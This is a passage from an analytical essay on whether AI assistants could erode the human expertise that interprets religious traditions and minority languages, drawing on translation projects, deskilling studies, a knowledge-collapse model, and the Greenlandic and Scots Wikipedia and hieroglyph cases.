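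Some artificial teachers are much easier to check. Researchers at the University of Texas trained a system on more than 1,000 hours of talks by Swami Sarvapriyananda, a Hindu monk in New York. When it attributed a statement to him, it could cite the video and the moment when he said it. Sarvapriyananda was impressed by its accuracy, but he doubts that any AI can be a guru, because a guru is supposed to have lived the teaching.

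Accounts like Yang Mun's could also reduce expertise indirectly, by drawing attention and donations away from the temples that train real monks. Follower counts can't show whether this is happening, because many of the followers may never have considered visiting a temple.

### Four ways to lose expertise

A community can lose its interpreters in several ways, and AI plays a different part in each.

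| What happens | Example | Part AI plays |
|---|---|---|
| Practised skills fade | A translator who has edited AI drafts for years struggles to translate unaided | It takes over the practice |
| Beginners never acquire the skill | A student has a model explain every verse and never learns the grammar | It does the exercises |
| Trained people leave | A translator resigns because the job has become correcting drafts | It makes the work less rewarding |
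| Institutions shrink | A seminary closes for lack of applicants | None at first |

The losses also differ in how hard they are to reverse. A translator whose Tibetan is rusty may recover it in months, and one who resigned might come back. A student who never learned it needs years of teaching. When a seminary closes, its teachers disperse, so the community loses its means of training replacements.

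The institutions that train people to interpret traditions were shrinking well before chatbots. By the Vatican's count, the number of men training for the Catholic priesthood fell from about 120,000 in 2011 to about 106,000 in 2023, though it rose in Africa. The Modern Language Association found that enrolments in languages other than English at American colleges fell by 16.6% between 2016 and 2021. That figure covers all such languages, so it is only a rough sign of enrolment in biblical Hebrew or classical Arabic. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, too late to explain most of the decline in trainee priests or any of the decline in language enrolments.

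Interpretive expertise was already declining before AI, which makes the effect of AI harder to detect. Parishioners without a priest may turn to an AI assistant because they have nobody else to ask. A survey would then show the heaviest AI use where expertise is scarcest, even if AI had caused none of the scarcity.

### Whether judging a translation takes the skill of making one

84000, an organisation that translates the Tibetan Buddhist canon into English, has made the most detailed argument that AI could erode a tradition's expertise. A good translator of a sutra knows Tibetan and Sanskrit grammar, the subject matter, the literary form, the relevant commentaries and modern scholarship. Translators acquire this knowledge through long practice and keep it by using it, and they need it to correct a machine's translation. So if they hand the drafting to a model, 84000 argues, they will gradually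 lose the ability to tell whether its drafts are right.

84000 argues that the skill of evaluating a translation is built on remembering what words mean and following a sentence, and can't survive without them. These are usually classed as lower-level skills, and evaluation as a higher-level one. On 84000's view, the obvious division of labour, in which the machine does the lower-level work, would undermine people's ability to evaluate translations.

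Recognising a good explanation of a sentence and translating it are partly separate abilities, since a half-trained reader can often follow an explanation of a sentence they couldn't translate. But somebody has to offer the explanation. A reviewer working alone with a fluent mistranslation has to notice the problem without help, which is much closer to translating.

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that reviewing drafts gives too little practice, because that depends on how the reviewer works. A reviewer who reads the Tibetan and decides what it means before looking at the draft is still translating. One who reads the English and checks the Tibetan only when something sounds odd gets practice only where the draft reads badly, and models' mistakes are often fluent. 84000's translators and editors report that the plausibility of AI output gives them a false sense of security.

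Another Tibetan project, the Khyentse Vision Project, has made the opposite choice and uses AI at every step of its workflow. It is translating about 30,000 pages by the 19th-century master Jamyang Khyentse Wangpo. In *Magic or Mayhem*, its director, Gunther, compares AI to the internet, which replaced trips to the library without anyone calling it pollution. An expert traditional scholar or lineage holder (a teacher authorised to pass on these texts) reviews every translation line by line, and the project's software tracks how much each translator relies on AI suggestions.

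Even so, Gunther sees a danger that translators will consult lineage holders less, ask fewer hard questions and wrestle less with ambiguity because the tool is convenient. The two projects largely agree about how the skill could be lost but disagree about whether good procedures can prevent it. For now, 84000 doesn't let AI draft its canonical translations.

84000 also worries that translators will leave. Many of them regard the work as a spiritual practice, and scholars who spent years mastering classical Tibetan may not stay to correct a machine's prose. This is a forecast, unsupported by figures on departures. Better training wouldn't prevent such a loss, because skilled translators could still resign.

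### Evidence from colonoscopy

The best-known study of deskilling by AI concerns doctors who look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that the share of these examinations that found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors were experienced, so a drop of about a fifth in a few months is alarming.

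A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a heavier workload or a different mix of patients. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

A later Norwegian trial did not find the effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

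| Doctors | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Of the 13 doctors, six found fewer growths in the last phase than in the first, five found more and two barely changed, which is roughly what chance would produce.

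The trial doesn't rule out a loss, though. The statistical range for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, one only 14.

Both results could also be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may wear off once the AI is gone. That would reassure hospitals more than a religious community, which is unlikely to lose access to its assistant. A rabbi who uses a model on most days and works unaided on the others is like the Polish doctors.

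Some evidence suggests that AI can even help train people. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reviewed the records of six doctors and found that those who had trained with detection software later did better on measures of quality. With only six doctors, the difference could easily be due to the individuals rather than their training.

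None of this applies easily to interpretation. Finding growths depends on watching a screen attentively, and attention can slacken within weeks. An interpreter depends more on vocabulary, grammar and long familiarity with texts, which probably fade more slowly but take far longer to rebuild. Open-ended diagnosis, in which a doctor weighs a patient's history and several possible explanations, is a closer parallel. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of it. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The trial did not test what doctors could do after months of using AI.

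### Evidence from offices and classrooms

To support its argument, 84000 quotes a paper from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work. The respondents described 936 tasks and reported how much critical thinking they had put into each. They reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI, and more when they were more confident in their own ability.

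The passage that 84000 quotes restates a point that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made about industrial automation in 1983, and is not one of these findings. She argued that a machine that handles routine cases leaves people to deal with exceptions they are out of practice at handling. The survey can't test that idea, because it recorded what people said about their effort on one occasion and never measured their skills. The survey is still relevant to a translator who trusts a draft and so checks it less, but it doesn't show whether the translator's ability then declines.

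Randomised experiments on learners give stronger evidence. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, complete tasks with a software library they didn't know. Half had an AI assistant. On a later quiz without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the rest. The assistant hadn't made them significantly faster. Those who had asked it to explain things tended to do better on the quiz than those who had let it write the code, though participants chose how to use it.

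Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than students who had only their books and notes, but scored 17% lower than them in a later exam without AI. A third group used a version that gave hints, written with teachers' help, instead of answers. They did even better in practice than the students with the ordinary chatbot, and no worse in the exam than those with only books and notes.

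These experiments apply fairly directly to beginners in a source language. Hebrew verb exercises are much like algebra exercises in that they have right answers and students learn by working them out. A student who has an assistant parse every verb may hand in perfect homework and still be unable to read the next chapter. The experiments are less relevant to later training, in which a student spends years discussing texts with a teacher. They also measured learning after an hour or a few weeks, so they can't show whether students eventually catch up.

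Evidence that AI impairs thinking more generally is weaker. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) discusses a small laboratory study of people writing essays. Most of those who wrote with a model couldn't quote from their essays afterwards, and had less connected brain activity while writing. The paper calls this weak evidence at most, partly because neuroscientists dispute whether the brain recordings show any impairment.

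### The knowledge-collapse model

Experiments on individuals leave out the way people learn from each other. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this learning mathematically in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. They assume that a good decision takes both general knowledge that a community shares and specific knowledge of the case at hand. For a widow who wants to remarry, the general knowledge is what the schools of law teach about guardians and why, and the specific knowledge is how those teachings apply to her.

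If the widow studies the question herself, she learns some of both. She may explain the general part to her sister or raise a good question in a class, which adds a little to what the community knows. That benefit goes almost entirely to other people, so she has no reason to consider it when deciding how hard to study. An assistant that tells her whether she may marry removes most of her own reason to study, and the community loses what she would have shared.

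In the model, the stock of general knowledge $X$ changes from one generation to the next according to

$$X_{t+1} = \left[\Sigma^2 + \frac{1}{X_t + \lambda I e_t}\right]^{-1}$$

Here $e_t$ is how much each person studies, $I$ is the number of people who pool what they learn, $\lambda$ is how much a unit of study adds to the shared stock of knowledge, and $\Sigma^2$ is the rate at which that knowledge goes out of date. As an invented example, let $\Sigma^2$ be 0.1. If study adds 5 units in each generation, the stock holds steady at 5. If an assistant reduces the amount added to 2 units, the stock falls to 4.1 in the next generation and eventually settles at about 3.6.

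General knowledge may keep declining, because the reward for studying also depends on it. Someone who understands nothing of Islamic law gains little from looking closely at one case. As general knowledge declines, people have less reason to study, so they study less and it declines further. Whether the decline continues to zero depends on how sharply people cut back when study becomes less rewarding. Acemoglu and colleagues measure this by the elasticity of effort, and in their model collapse becomes possible when it exceeds 4. At an elasticity of 4, a 10% fall in the reward for studying would cut study by about 34%.

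Below that threshold, a more accurate assistant leaves the community with less general knowledge, but some always remains. Above it, a community whose general knowledge falls below a tipping point eventually loses all of it. If the assistant is accurate enough, the tipping point disappears and every community eventually loses its general knowledge, however much it had at the start.

Kallel and El Louadi stress that this result is conditional, although popular accounts presented it as proof that AI will destroy human knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate the elasticity, and the figure of 4 depends on the equations they chose. The closest real-world evidence comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions in public. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. Programmers may have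 stopped reasoning through these problems or may have started doing so in private chats, and the number of questions doesn't show which.

Religious traditions, like Stack Overflow, have public records of questions and answers. Rabbis have published collections of their answers to legal questions (responsa) for over a thousand years, and muftis publish fatwas. If people put such questions to an AI assistant instead, the rabbi loses some practice and the answer may never enter the public record. But a rabbi who no longer has to answer fifty routine questions a week might write more about the difficult ones. Kallel and El Louadi say their model's central mechanism would fail if people systematically redirected their effort in this way.

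### How well the model fits a religious tradition

The model fits religion imperfectly. In the model, knowledge decays because the world changes, as when a new disease makes old medical knowledge less useful. But the Quran doesn't change, and a religious tradition's knowledge decays mostly because its interpreters die and new cases arise. The model also assumes that each generation inherits all of the previous one's knowledge, apart from what has gone out of date. A library of Hebrew commentaries is much less useful if nobody can read Hebrew, so the model underestimates how much knowledge is lost between generations.

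It also assumes that specific advice is worthless to someone with no general knowledge, which seems too strong here. The widow can follow a correct ruling without understanding the law behind it, but she can't tell whether the ruling is correct. For a religious community, then, the greater danger is that advice will still be useful most of the time, but nobody will be able to identify the exceptions.

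Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model leaves out the elders and teachers in real communities whose main purpose is to preserve what the community knows. Everyone in the model studies for private benefit, and general knowledge is only a by-product. An assistant that answers the widow's question doesn't remove the elders' and teachers' reason to teach. In the formula, their work adds a constant amount to the stock of general knowledge in each generation, so the stock can never fall to zero.

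The objection is particularly strong for religions, which train interpreters in monasteries, seminaries and yeshivas. Acemoglu and colleagues make a related point about medicine, where compulsory training stops students from cutting back much on learning. The Stone Center's summary of their model, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), says that AI erodes collective knowledge in such professions but does not eliminate it.

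But the protection Robbins describes lasts only as long as there are elders to provide it. A tradition whose seminaries are closing for reasons that predate AI is losing the people who would have protected it from the spiral. AI might do little harm to a community with a hundred full-time scholars and a great deal to one with two, even if ordinary members of both used it in the same way.

Acemoglu and colleagues would respond to the danger by making AI less accurate. The Stone Center describes a temporary moratorium on personalised AI advice while the community rebuilds its knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on accuracy. Applied to religion, this would mean deliberately giving people worse rulings, including people who have nobody else to ask. The model also supports a gentler remedy, because anything that helps people share what they learn makes collapse less likely.

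### The case that AI widens learning

People have worried before that sacred learning would suffer when a machine took over part of the work. In 1492 the German abbot Johannes Trithemius wrote *In Praise of Scribes*, which he had printed two years later. It urged monks to keep copying books by hand despite the printing press, partly because copying a text fixes it in the mind. 84000 defends translating on similar grounds. Trithemius was right that the skill would decline, but printing also brought new people into scholarship. Johannes Reuchlin's Hebrew grammar and dictionary of 1506 helped readers of Latin learn Hebrew when few of them could find a teacher.

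Machine translation could do the same. According to 84000, about 30% of the Kangyur, the part of the Tibetan canon that contains the Buddha's words, and nearly all of the Tengyur, the even larger collection of treatises and commentaries, have yet to appear in English. Hardly anyone learns a difficult language to read a book they have never heard of. If a rough machine translation introduced thousands of people to a commentary, a few of them might want to read the original, which could increase the supply of future translators.

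Assistants can also teach. A convert who lives hours from the nearest synagogue can ask about a Hebrew verb at any hour, and ask again without feeling foolish. ABC News' *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026) reports that growing numbers of spiritual seekers value AI because it is non-judgmental. The Turkish experiment suggests that a tutor that gives hints needn't harm learning. Experienced interpreters can get more done, as Rabbi Nataf did by reviewing Claude's draft translation of Kli Yakar instead of starting from scratch.

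The model by Acemoglu and colleagues supports part of this case. Printing raised $I$, the number of people who could pool what they knew, and in the model a higher $I$ always leads people to study more and leaves the community better off. An assistant that finds parallel passages across several canons also raises $I$. But pooling has its own risk if everything passes through one system. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, a companion paper by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), shows that replacing specialised local sources with a single global one worsens learning about at least one topic. For a tradition, that topic could be the teaching of a small school.

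Printing made more copies of a text, but people still had to read and interpret them. An AI assistant can do that for them. It can explain a Hebrew sentence word by word, which makes study easier, as Reuchlin's grammar did, or it can give a finished ruling, which makes study unnecessary. The same product does both, often in the same conversation, so its effect on expertise depends on what people ask for and what it offers by default.

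More readers also don't automatically mean more people who can check a translation against the Hebrew. What matters for that is how many of them go on to learn the language. Let $N$ be the number of people a translation newly attracts and $p$ the share of them who eventually learn to read the source. Let $S$ be the number who would have learned anyway and $q$ the share of those who now don't bother. The number of people who can read the source grows only if

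$$N\,p > S\,q$$

Suppose a translation attracts 10,000 new readers, but 20% of the 300 people who would have learned Hebrew without it no longer do. The community loses 60 readers of Hebrew. If 1% of the new readers learn the language, the community gains 100, for a net increase of 40, but if only 0.5% do, it gains 50, for a net decrease of 10. Whether the translation raises or lowers the number of Hebrew readers can therefore depend on a difference of half a percentage point in a rate that is hard to guess.

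### Data that would show which effect is larger

Libraries and schools could estimate both sides of that inequality. An online library such as Sefaria could see how many readers of a new English translation later begin to look up Hebrew words, and compare them with readers of similar untranslated commentaries. Language schools could ask new students why they enrolled, and ask those who drop out whether they now use a model instead. Enrolments alone would mislead, because they were falling before AI arrived. A more informative test would compare enrolments in languages that models translate well with enrolments in languages they translate badly. If AI discourages study, enrolments should fall faster in the first group.

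A randomised trial could test 84000's argument. Half of the students in a Tibetan course would translate each passage before seeing a model's version, and the other half would edit the model's draft. After a year, both groups would work without AI. They would translate a new passage and look for errors that the researchers had planted in a fluent translation. If the students who had edited drafts did worse than the others at translating but equally well at finding errors, 84000 would be wrong that people keep or lose the two skills together. Repeating the test every year with working translators would show whether they lose skills they already have.

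The most useful records about interpreters would show how many and what kinds of questions people still bring them, and whether the difficult ones are increasing or disappearing. Organisations that adopt AI drafting could also record how many translators leave and why.

A decline in expertise is hard to measure in a small tradition. To distinguish people who catch 80% of planted errors from people who catch 70%, a study needs about 290 judgements from each group, and more if a few people make most of the judgements. A language with a dozen expert readers can't easily supply that many. Testing experts is also the slowest way to detect a decline, since most of those working today trained before chatbots existed and may stay in their posts for decades. Counting the beginners who can read an unfamiliar page without help would reveal a decline much sooner.

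## What happened to errors when few people could read the sources

The argument's fourth premise is that a model's errors go uncaught once nobody can judge claims about a tradition without it. No community has reached that point, so nobody can test the premise directly. The closest evidence comes from errors that spread while competent readers were scarce or weren't looking. People who didn't speak Greenlandic filled much of the Greenlandic Wikipedia with machine translations. An American teenager who didn't speak Scots wrote about a third of the Scots edition. After the last Egyptian priests who could read hieroglyphs died, scholars believed false explanations of the signs for more than a thousand years.

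The Scots and Egyptian errors give some idea of how long mistakes last when few people can read the language of a text, since checking a claim about the text usually means reading that language. The comparison is limited because AI had no part in these errors and an encyclopedia is not a religious tradition.

### Greenlandic Wikipedia

Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, any of whom could have edited its Wikipedia. Only one or two Greenlanders did so over two decades, according to *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, which reproduces the decision to shut the site. Eurac Research's *Greenland* cites a 2025 MIT report that found non-speakers had produced much of the content using machine translation.

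The translations first came from experimental programs for Greenlandic and later from AI tools such as Google Translate. Many contained grammatical errors, absurd factual claims and meaningless words. One long Greenlandic word can express what takes a whole sentence in English, so a program that joins the parts wrongly may produce a word that no speaker recognises. Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the site, found that many pages looked like plausible Greenlandic only to people who did not know the language.

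Plenty of people could have caught these errors. Greenland has an official language authority, Oqaasileriffik, with 12 members. The decision mentions a "seemingly negative attitude" towards the project in Greenland but doesn't explain it. Danish probably played a part, because many Greenlanders read it. The people best able to repair the site had little need of it, since they could look a subject up in Danish faster than they could rewrite an unintelligible page.

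The Greenlandic Wikipedia had one active administrator left, who had academic expertise in the language, to find and delete nonsense. On 12 September 2025 the language committee of Wikimedia, the movement behind Wikipedia, accepted a proposal to close the site, partly because it lacked a real community of editors and risked harming the language. Any remaining content was to move to the Incubator, where Wikimedia keeps trial editions.

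The decision doesn't give dates for individual pages, so it is unclear how long a typical error stayed up. One trained reader could recognise the errors but couldn't write a replacement encyclopedia alone.

More speakers would not necessarily have helped. *The Inari Saami Wikipedia* describes an edition in a language of northern Finland with only about 400 to 450 speakers. That community was far smaller than Greenland's but more used to working on its language together. It had spent decades running "language nests", nurseries that immerse children in Inari Saami, and teaching the language to adults who had missed out on it.

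### How bad pages could teach models bad Greenlandic

A bad page can do harm even if no Greenlander ever reads it. Suppose a translation program produces a faulty sentence and someone publishes it on Wikipedia. A developer collects the page as an example of Greenlandic and trains a model on it. The model learns the fault, people use the model to write more pages, and the next developer collects those.

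There is good evidence for the steps up to training. The decision to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia describes the faulty translations. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2024) describes Wikipedia as a common source of training text for multilingual models. Developers have also used Wikipedia as a standard of good writing when choosing which other web pages to keep, and to train software that sorts web pages by language. If such software learned Greenlandic from machine translations, it might be especially good at finding more of them.

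Tatariya and colleagues ran ordinary programs for cleaning web text on every edition of Wikipedia except the English one. The programs removed 29% of the articles and 12% of the text. In the Yoruba edition, they removed almost 60% of the articles as exact duplicates, many of which contained only a word meaning "Reference". The edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, had about six million articles. By an earlier estimate, automated programs had written 99% of them.

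The researchers then trained small models on the original and the cleaned text. The cleaned text usually worked as well or better, and in Cebuano it made the models 12% better at sorting texts by topic. In Acehnese, an Indonesian language with only 13,000 articles, the cleaned text made them worse at the same task, probably because cleaning left too little to learn from, which may also happen in other small languages.

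These results show that poor pages can make a model worse, but the models tested classify text rather than write it, so the results don't show that a chatbot will repeat a particular mistake. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) warns that models trained on translated web pages may reproduce patterns in those pages, but it doesn't demonstrate this either. None of these studies follows an error from a translation program into Wikipedia, then into a model and out again, so the fear that errors multiply as they circulate remains unconfirmed.

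Greenlandic text online also includes better sources than Wikipedia, but they don't automatically make up for the bad ones. Jones (2022), in *Finetuning a Kalaallisut-English machine translation system using web-crawled data*, collected more than 93,000 Greenlandic sentences from about 30 multilingual websites, matched them with similar Danish sentences, translated the Danish into English and used the resulting pairs to train a Greenlandic-to-English translator. The pairs were too few and too unreliable to improve it.

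How bad the loop could get depends on how much correct text enters it. Suppose that each new model learns only from text published since the previous one. Speakers write a share $h$ of that text, without errors, and the previous model writes the rest. If $b_t$ is the share of wrong sentences in one model's training text, and the model repeats those errors and also spoils a share $e$ of the sentences it would otherwise get right, the next model's training text will have an error share of

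$$b_{t+1} = (1-h)\,[\,b_t + e\,(1-b_t)\,]$$

With $e$ at 10%, errors settle at about 9% of the text if speakers write half of it and at 47% if they write a tenth. If speakers write nothing, errors eventually make up all of the text. This calculation exaggerates the danger because real developers keep older text and filter what they collect, but it still shows how much a modest number of active writers can reduce errors.

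Control over the training text matters for the same reason. In *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say*, Baker (2026) reports that developers in Canada's Inuit regions want communities to keep ownership of technology for Inuktitut, a relative of Greenlandic.

### Scots Wikipedia

In the 2011 census, about 1.5 million people said they could speak Scots, a close relative of English. Verdict reports that one American user, a native English speaker, made more than 100,000 edits to the Scots Wikipedia between 2013 and 2020. Estimates of how many articles the user created range from 20,000 to nearly 23,000.

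*The Big Wiki Rewrite* (Scots Language Centre, 2020) dates the start of the editing to around 2008, but it also gives the user's age as 12 at the start and 19 in 2020, which fits 2013 much better. The oldest of these errors therefore went uncorrected for about seven years.

The user wanted to promote the language. According to the Herald, the user apparently wrote articles in English, looked up individual words in online Scots translators and left the rest unchanged. The grammar stayed English, and much of the Scots vocabulary was wrong.

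People noticed that the Scots Wikipedia was odd long before they knew why. In 2014 a journalist at Slate compared its language to a transcript of someone speaking English with a Scottish accent, and reported that a Wikipedia editor had proposed closing the site, believing it was a joke. According to the Scots Language Centre, some Scots speakers had also "long been pointing out" that something was wrong, but their complaints changed little. A reader who finds one bad article can blame one careless editor, and has no particular reason to suspect the other articles.

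In August 2020, a man from Northern Ireland named Dempsey, who had studied Scots, posted on Reddit that a single user was responsible for a huge number of the articles on Scots Wikipedia. He could establish this because Wikipedia keeps a public record of who made each edit. Once people knew which user was responsible, they knew which articles to suspect, and within days more than 100 people had offered to help rewrite them.

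Discovering the problem therefore required both a reader who knew Scots and a record that connected the errors. An assistant's mistakes are harder to connect because it gives most of its answers in private conversations. A rabbi who catches one false explanation can't look up who else received it, and may assume it was a one-off.

The repairs were slow even with willing speakers. At one article a week each, 100 volunteers would have needed more than four years to rewrite 23,000 articles. Editors instead deleted most of the user's work. The site had about 55,000 articles in 2018, about 40,000 in 2021 and about 34,000 in November 2026.

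### A thousand Welsh articles

The National Library of Wales has also published machine-written text in a minority language, but had people read it first. *Developing responsible approaches to AI generated content in the Welsh language* (Evans, 2026) explains how the library produced 1,000 biographies of people in film, television and music for the Welsh Wikipedia.

Evans limited what the AI had to write. Dates, birthplaces and lists of films came from Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts, and ordinary software turned them into sentences. ChatGPT then summarised the English Wikipedia article in 100 to 150 words of Welsh. The Welsh was sometimes poor when the model summarised and translated in one step, and much better when it did so in two.

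Evans proofread every summary. A very small number misstated facts, apparently because the model misread the English, and Evans detected no hallucinations. Most problems were in the translation. For example, ChatGPT often turned "silent films" into *ffilmau tawel*, or "quiet films". Evans could correct repeated mistakes like this in all the articles at once, but had to fix others one by one. Almost all 1,000 texts needed some small correction.

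Next, Evans published a sample for the other Welsh editors to review. They found inconsistent terminology and grammatical errors that a careful first review had missed. The main batch went online only after they agreed. Evans doesn't estimate how many errors got past both reviews, but says the whole process took a fraction of the time needed to write the articles from scratch.

The Welsh edition had 29 active editors in the month before Evans wrote, compared with nearly 39,000 for English. The summaries came to between 100,000 and 150,000 words, about the length of a long novel, which one person can proofread. So a small group can keep up with a model's output if the group controls how fast the text appears. Nobody in the Greenlandic or Scots editions limited new articles to what competent readers could check.

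Editors account for only part of the difference, though. ChatGPT probably writes better Welsh than the early translation programs wrote Greenlandic. Film biographies are also easier to check than a model's commentary on scripture would be, since Evans could compare each summary with the English article.

Without Welsh readers, "quiet films" might have appeared in many articles. The repetition could have made it look like the established term to learners and to any model trained on the pages. Evans hopes that corrected articles will instead give future models better Welsh to learn from.

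### Egyptian hieroglyphs

Greenlandic and Scots still had speakers who could correct the errors on Wikipedia, but eventually no one could read hieroglyphs. Priests at the temple of Isis at Philae carved the last known hieroglyphic inscription in AD 394. The last known text in demotic, a more cursive script for the same language, dates from 452. By then Egypt was turning to Christianity, and Egyptian Christians wrote in the Coptic alphabet, which comes mostly from Greek.

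The main error about hieroglyphs began while some people could still read them. In the first century BC, the Greek historian Diodorus Siculus wrote that the signs stood for ideas, not sounds. Egyptian priests could have told him that many signs stand for sounds. The error persisted after the last of these priests died, when no one was left who could refute it.

The *Hieroglyphica*, a Greek book attributed to a fifth-century Egyptian named Horapollo, made the error more persuasive. Its 189 short entries explain hieroglyphs as allegories, and more of the meanings it gives are wrong than right. For instance, it correctly says that a picture of a goose can mean "son", but explains this by saying that geese love their young more than other animals do. The real reason is that the Egyptian words for "goose" and "son" had the same consonants. A scholar who somehow confirmed the meaning "son" would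 have had more confidence in a false account of how the script worked.

Around 1420, the Italian traveller Cristoforo Buondelmonti obtained a copy of Horapollo's *Hieroglyphica*, which interpreted Egyptian hieroglyphs as symbols of ideas. The book became very popular among Renaissance scholars. In the 1650s the German Jesuit Athanasius Kircher, working from similar assumptions, turned inscriptions of a few signs into long sentences of mystical doctrine. Most scholars rejected his translations and some ridiculed them, but nobody could produce a correct one.

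Other scholars came closer to the truth, with little effect. Ibn Wahshiyya, writing in Arabic in the ninth or tenth century, recognised that hieroglyphs could represent sounds, centuries before Europeans accepted it. In 1797 the Danish scholar Jørgen Zoëga pointed out that there were too few different signs for each to stand for one word. Anyone with enough inscriptions could have counted the signs without knowing Egyptian, but Zoëga couldn't work out from the count what any of them meant.

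In 1799 French soldiers found the Rosetta Stone, which carries the same decree in hieroglyphs, demotic and Greek. Scholars could read the Greek, so they had a translation to work from. They still needed more than 20 years to decipher the hieroglyphs, partly because the three versions don't match word for word and much of the hieroglyphic text is missing.

The French scholar Jean-François Champollion made the decisive advance in 1822 by comparing royal names, which Egyptian scribes wrote inside oval rings. He assigned a sound to each sign in Ptolemy's name, then checked those sounds against Cleopatra's name in another inscription. If he was right, the signs for *l*, *o* and *p* should be second, fourth and fifth in her name, and they were. The *t* didn't match, which he explained by supposing that two signs could stand for the same sound.

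Egyptians might still have spelled out only foreign names, as the English scholar Thomas Young believed. Coptic, the last form of the Egyptian language, helped to rule that out. It survived in the worship of the Coptic Church after people stopped speaking it. Champollion examined a ring that began with a circle, perhaps a picture of the sun, and ended with two signs that he already read as *s*. The Coptic word for "sun" is *re*. If the sign in between was *m*, the name was Ramesses, an Egyptian king known from Greek sources. On the Rosetta Stone, the *m* and *s* signs appear together where the Greek text refers to birth, and the Coptic for "birth" is *mise*.

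Champollion still made mistakes. He didn't realise that many signs represent two or three consonants, which Karl Richard Lepsius pointed out in 1837. By the 1850s scholars could translate whole texts. Champollion had announced his decipherment about 1,370 years after the last known demotic inscription, and the *Hieroglyphica* had misled European scholars for about 400 of those years.

### When people can recover from an error

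The Egyptian case shows that "errors go uncaught" is too strong as a general claim. For centuries nobody could read the inscriptions, but people could relearn how to read them because the right evidence survived. The table shows roughly what people can still check with different kinds of evidence.

| What survives | What people can still check |
|---|---|
| The original texts and people who read them | Quotations, translations and many interpretations |
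| The original texts, a translation and a related language | Much of the same, but perhaps only after decades of work |
| The original texts alone | Patterns and contradictions, but rarely meanings |
| Later descriptions alone | Whether the descriptions agree |
| No record | Almost nothing after the last practitioners die |

Traditions with large written canons are in a much stronger position than ancient Egypt was. Even if a community lost its last reader of Hebrew, Arabic or Tibetan, there would still be grammars, dictionaries and many translations, and probably readers elsewhere. A determined person could learn the language and find a model's mistranslations. Checking a model's answers about new cases would be harder, because they would have to learn how interpreters reasoned as well as what they wrote.

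Errors are also easier to correct when the surviving evidence doesn't contain them. Inscriptions carved before the *Hieroglyphica* existed couldn't have copied its mistakes, so they were an independent check on it. Someone who tries to learn a small language from the web in 2080 may not have such a check if speakers' writing and machine translations are mixed together without dates or names. Tatariya and colleagues note that cleaning programs can't easily identify translated text in such languages without human evaluation. Their programs catch duplicates and foreign alphabets, but a person has to read the text to find a fluent mistranslation.

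For oral teaching and practice, the premise is much closer to the truth. Aeon's *Generative AI has access to a small slice of human knowledge* (2025) argues that popular models marginalise knowledge held in oral traditions and embodied practice. Suppose a model wrongly tells villagers that their mourners used to stop wailing at sunset, and only one old woman remembers otherwise. She can correct the error while she is alive, but she leaves no written record to check after her death. A recording, a traveller's diary or a similar custom in the next valley might raise doubts, but could hardly settle what her own village did.

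The known cases also make recovery look more likely than it is, because they are all errors that somebody found. They can't include a false account of a custom that replaced the true one without leaving a trace. So they show that recovery is possible, but not how often it happens.

### What delay costs

A correction comes too late for people who have already acted on the mistake. If an assistant tells a Hanafi widow that she can't marry without a guardian, and she gives up the marriage, a scholar who catches the error 40 years later can't help her. When a community uses its tradition to make decisions, the harm from an error that lasts a lifetime can't be undone for many of the people it affects.

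Meanwhile, people build on the mistake. Renaissance artists developed their own symbolism from the *Hieroglyphica*, so a misunderstanding of Egyptian writing became a European tradition. Dempsey complained on Reddit that Wikipedia's readers had been "exposed to a mangled rendering of English being called Scots". Some of them may have concluded that Scots was only badly spelled English. Deleting the articles doesn't change those readers' minds or remove the text from models already trained on it.

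Being able to read a tradition's texts again doesn't restore everything that was lost. Egyptologists can now read prayers that nobody understood for over a thousand years, but hieroglyphs don't record most vowels, and no priest was left to teach anyone how to pronounce the prayers.

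## Ways of keeping human interpreters involved

Communities that still have interpreters can try to keep them. Institutions that adopt AI often promise a "human in the loop", which could mean a monk who translates a scripture and then has a model check it for slips, or one who reads a few of a chatbot's answers once a month. The first monk will probably still be able to judge a translation in ten years, but the second may not. How much skill an arrangement preserves depends on what it requires people to do, and on whether beginners get to do any of it.

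### Refusing AI altogether

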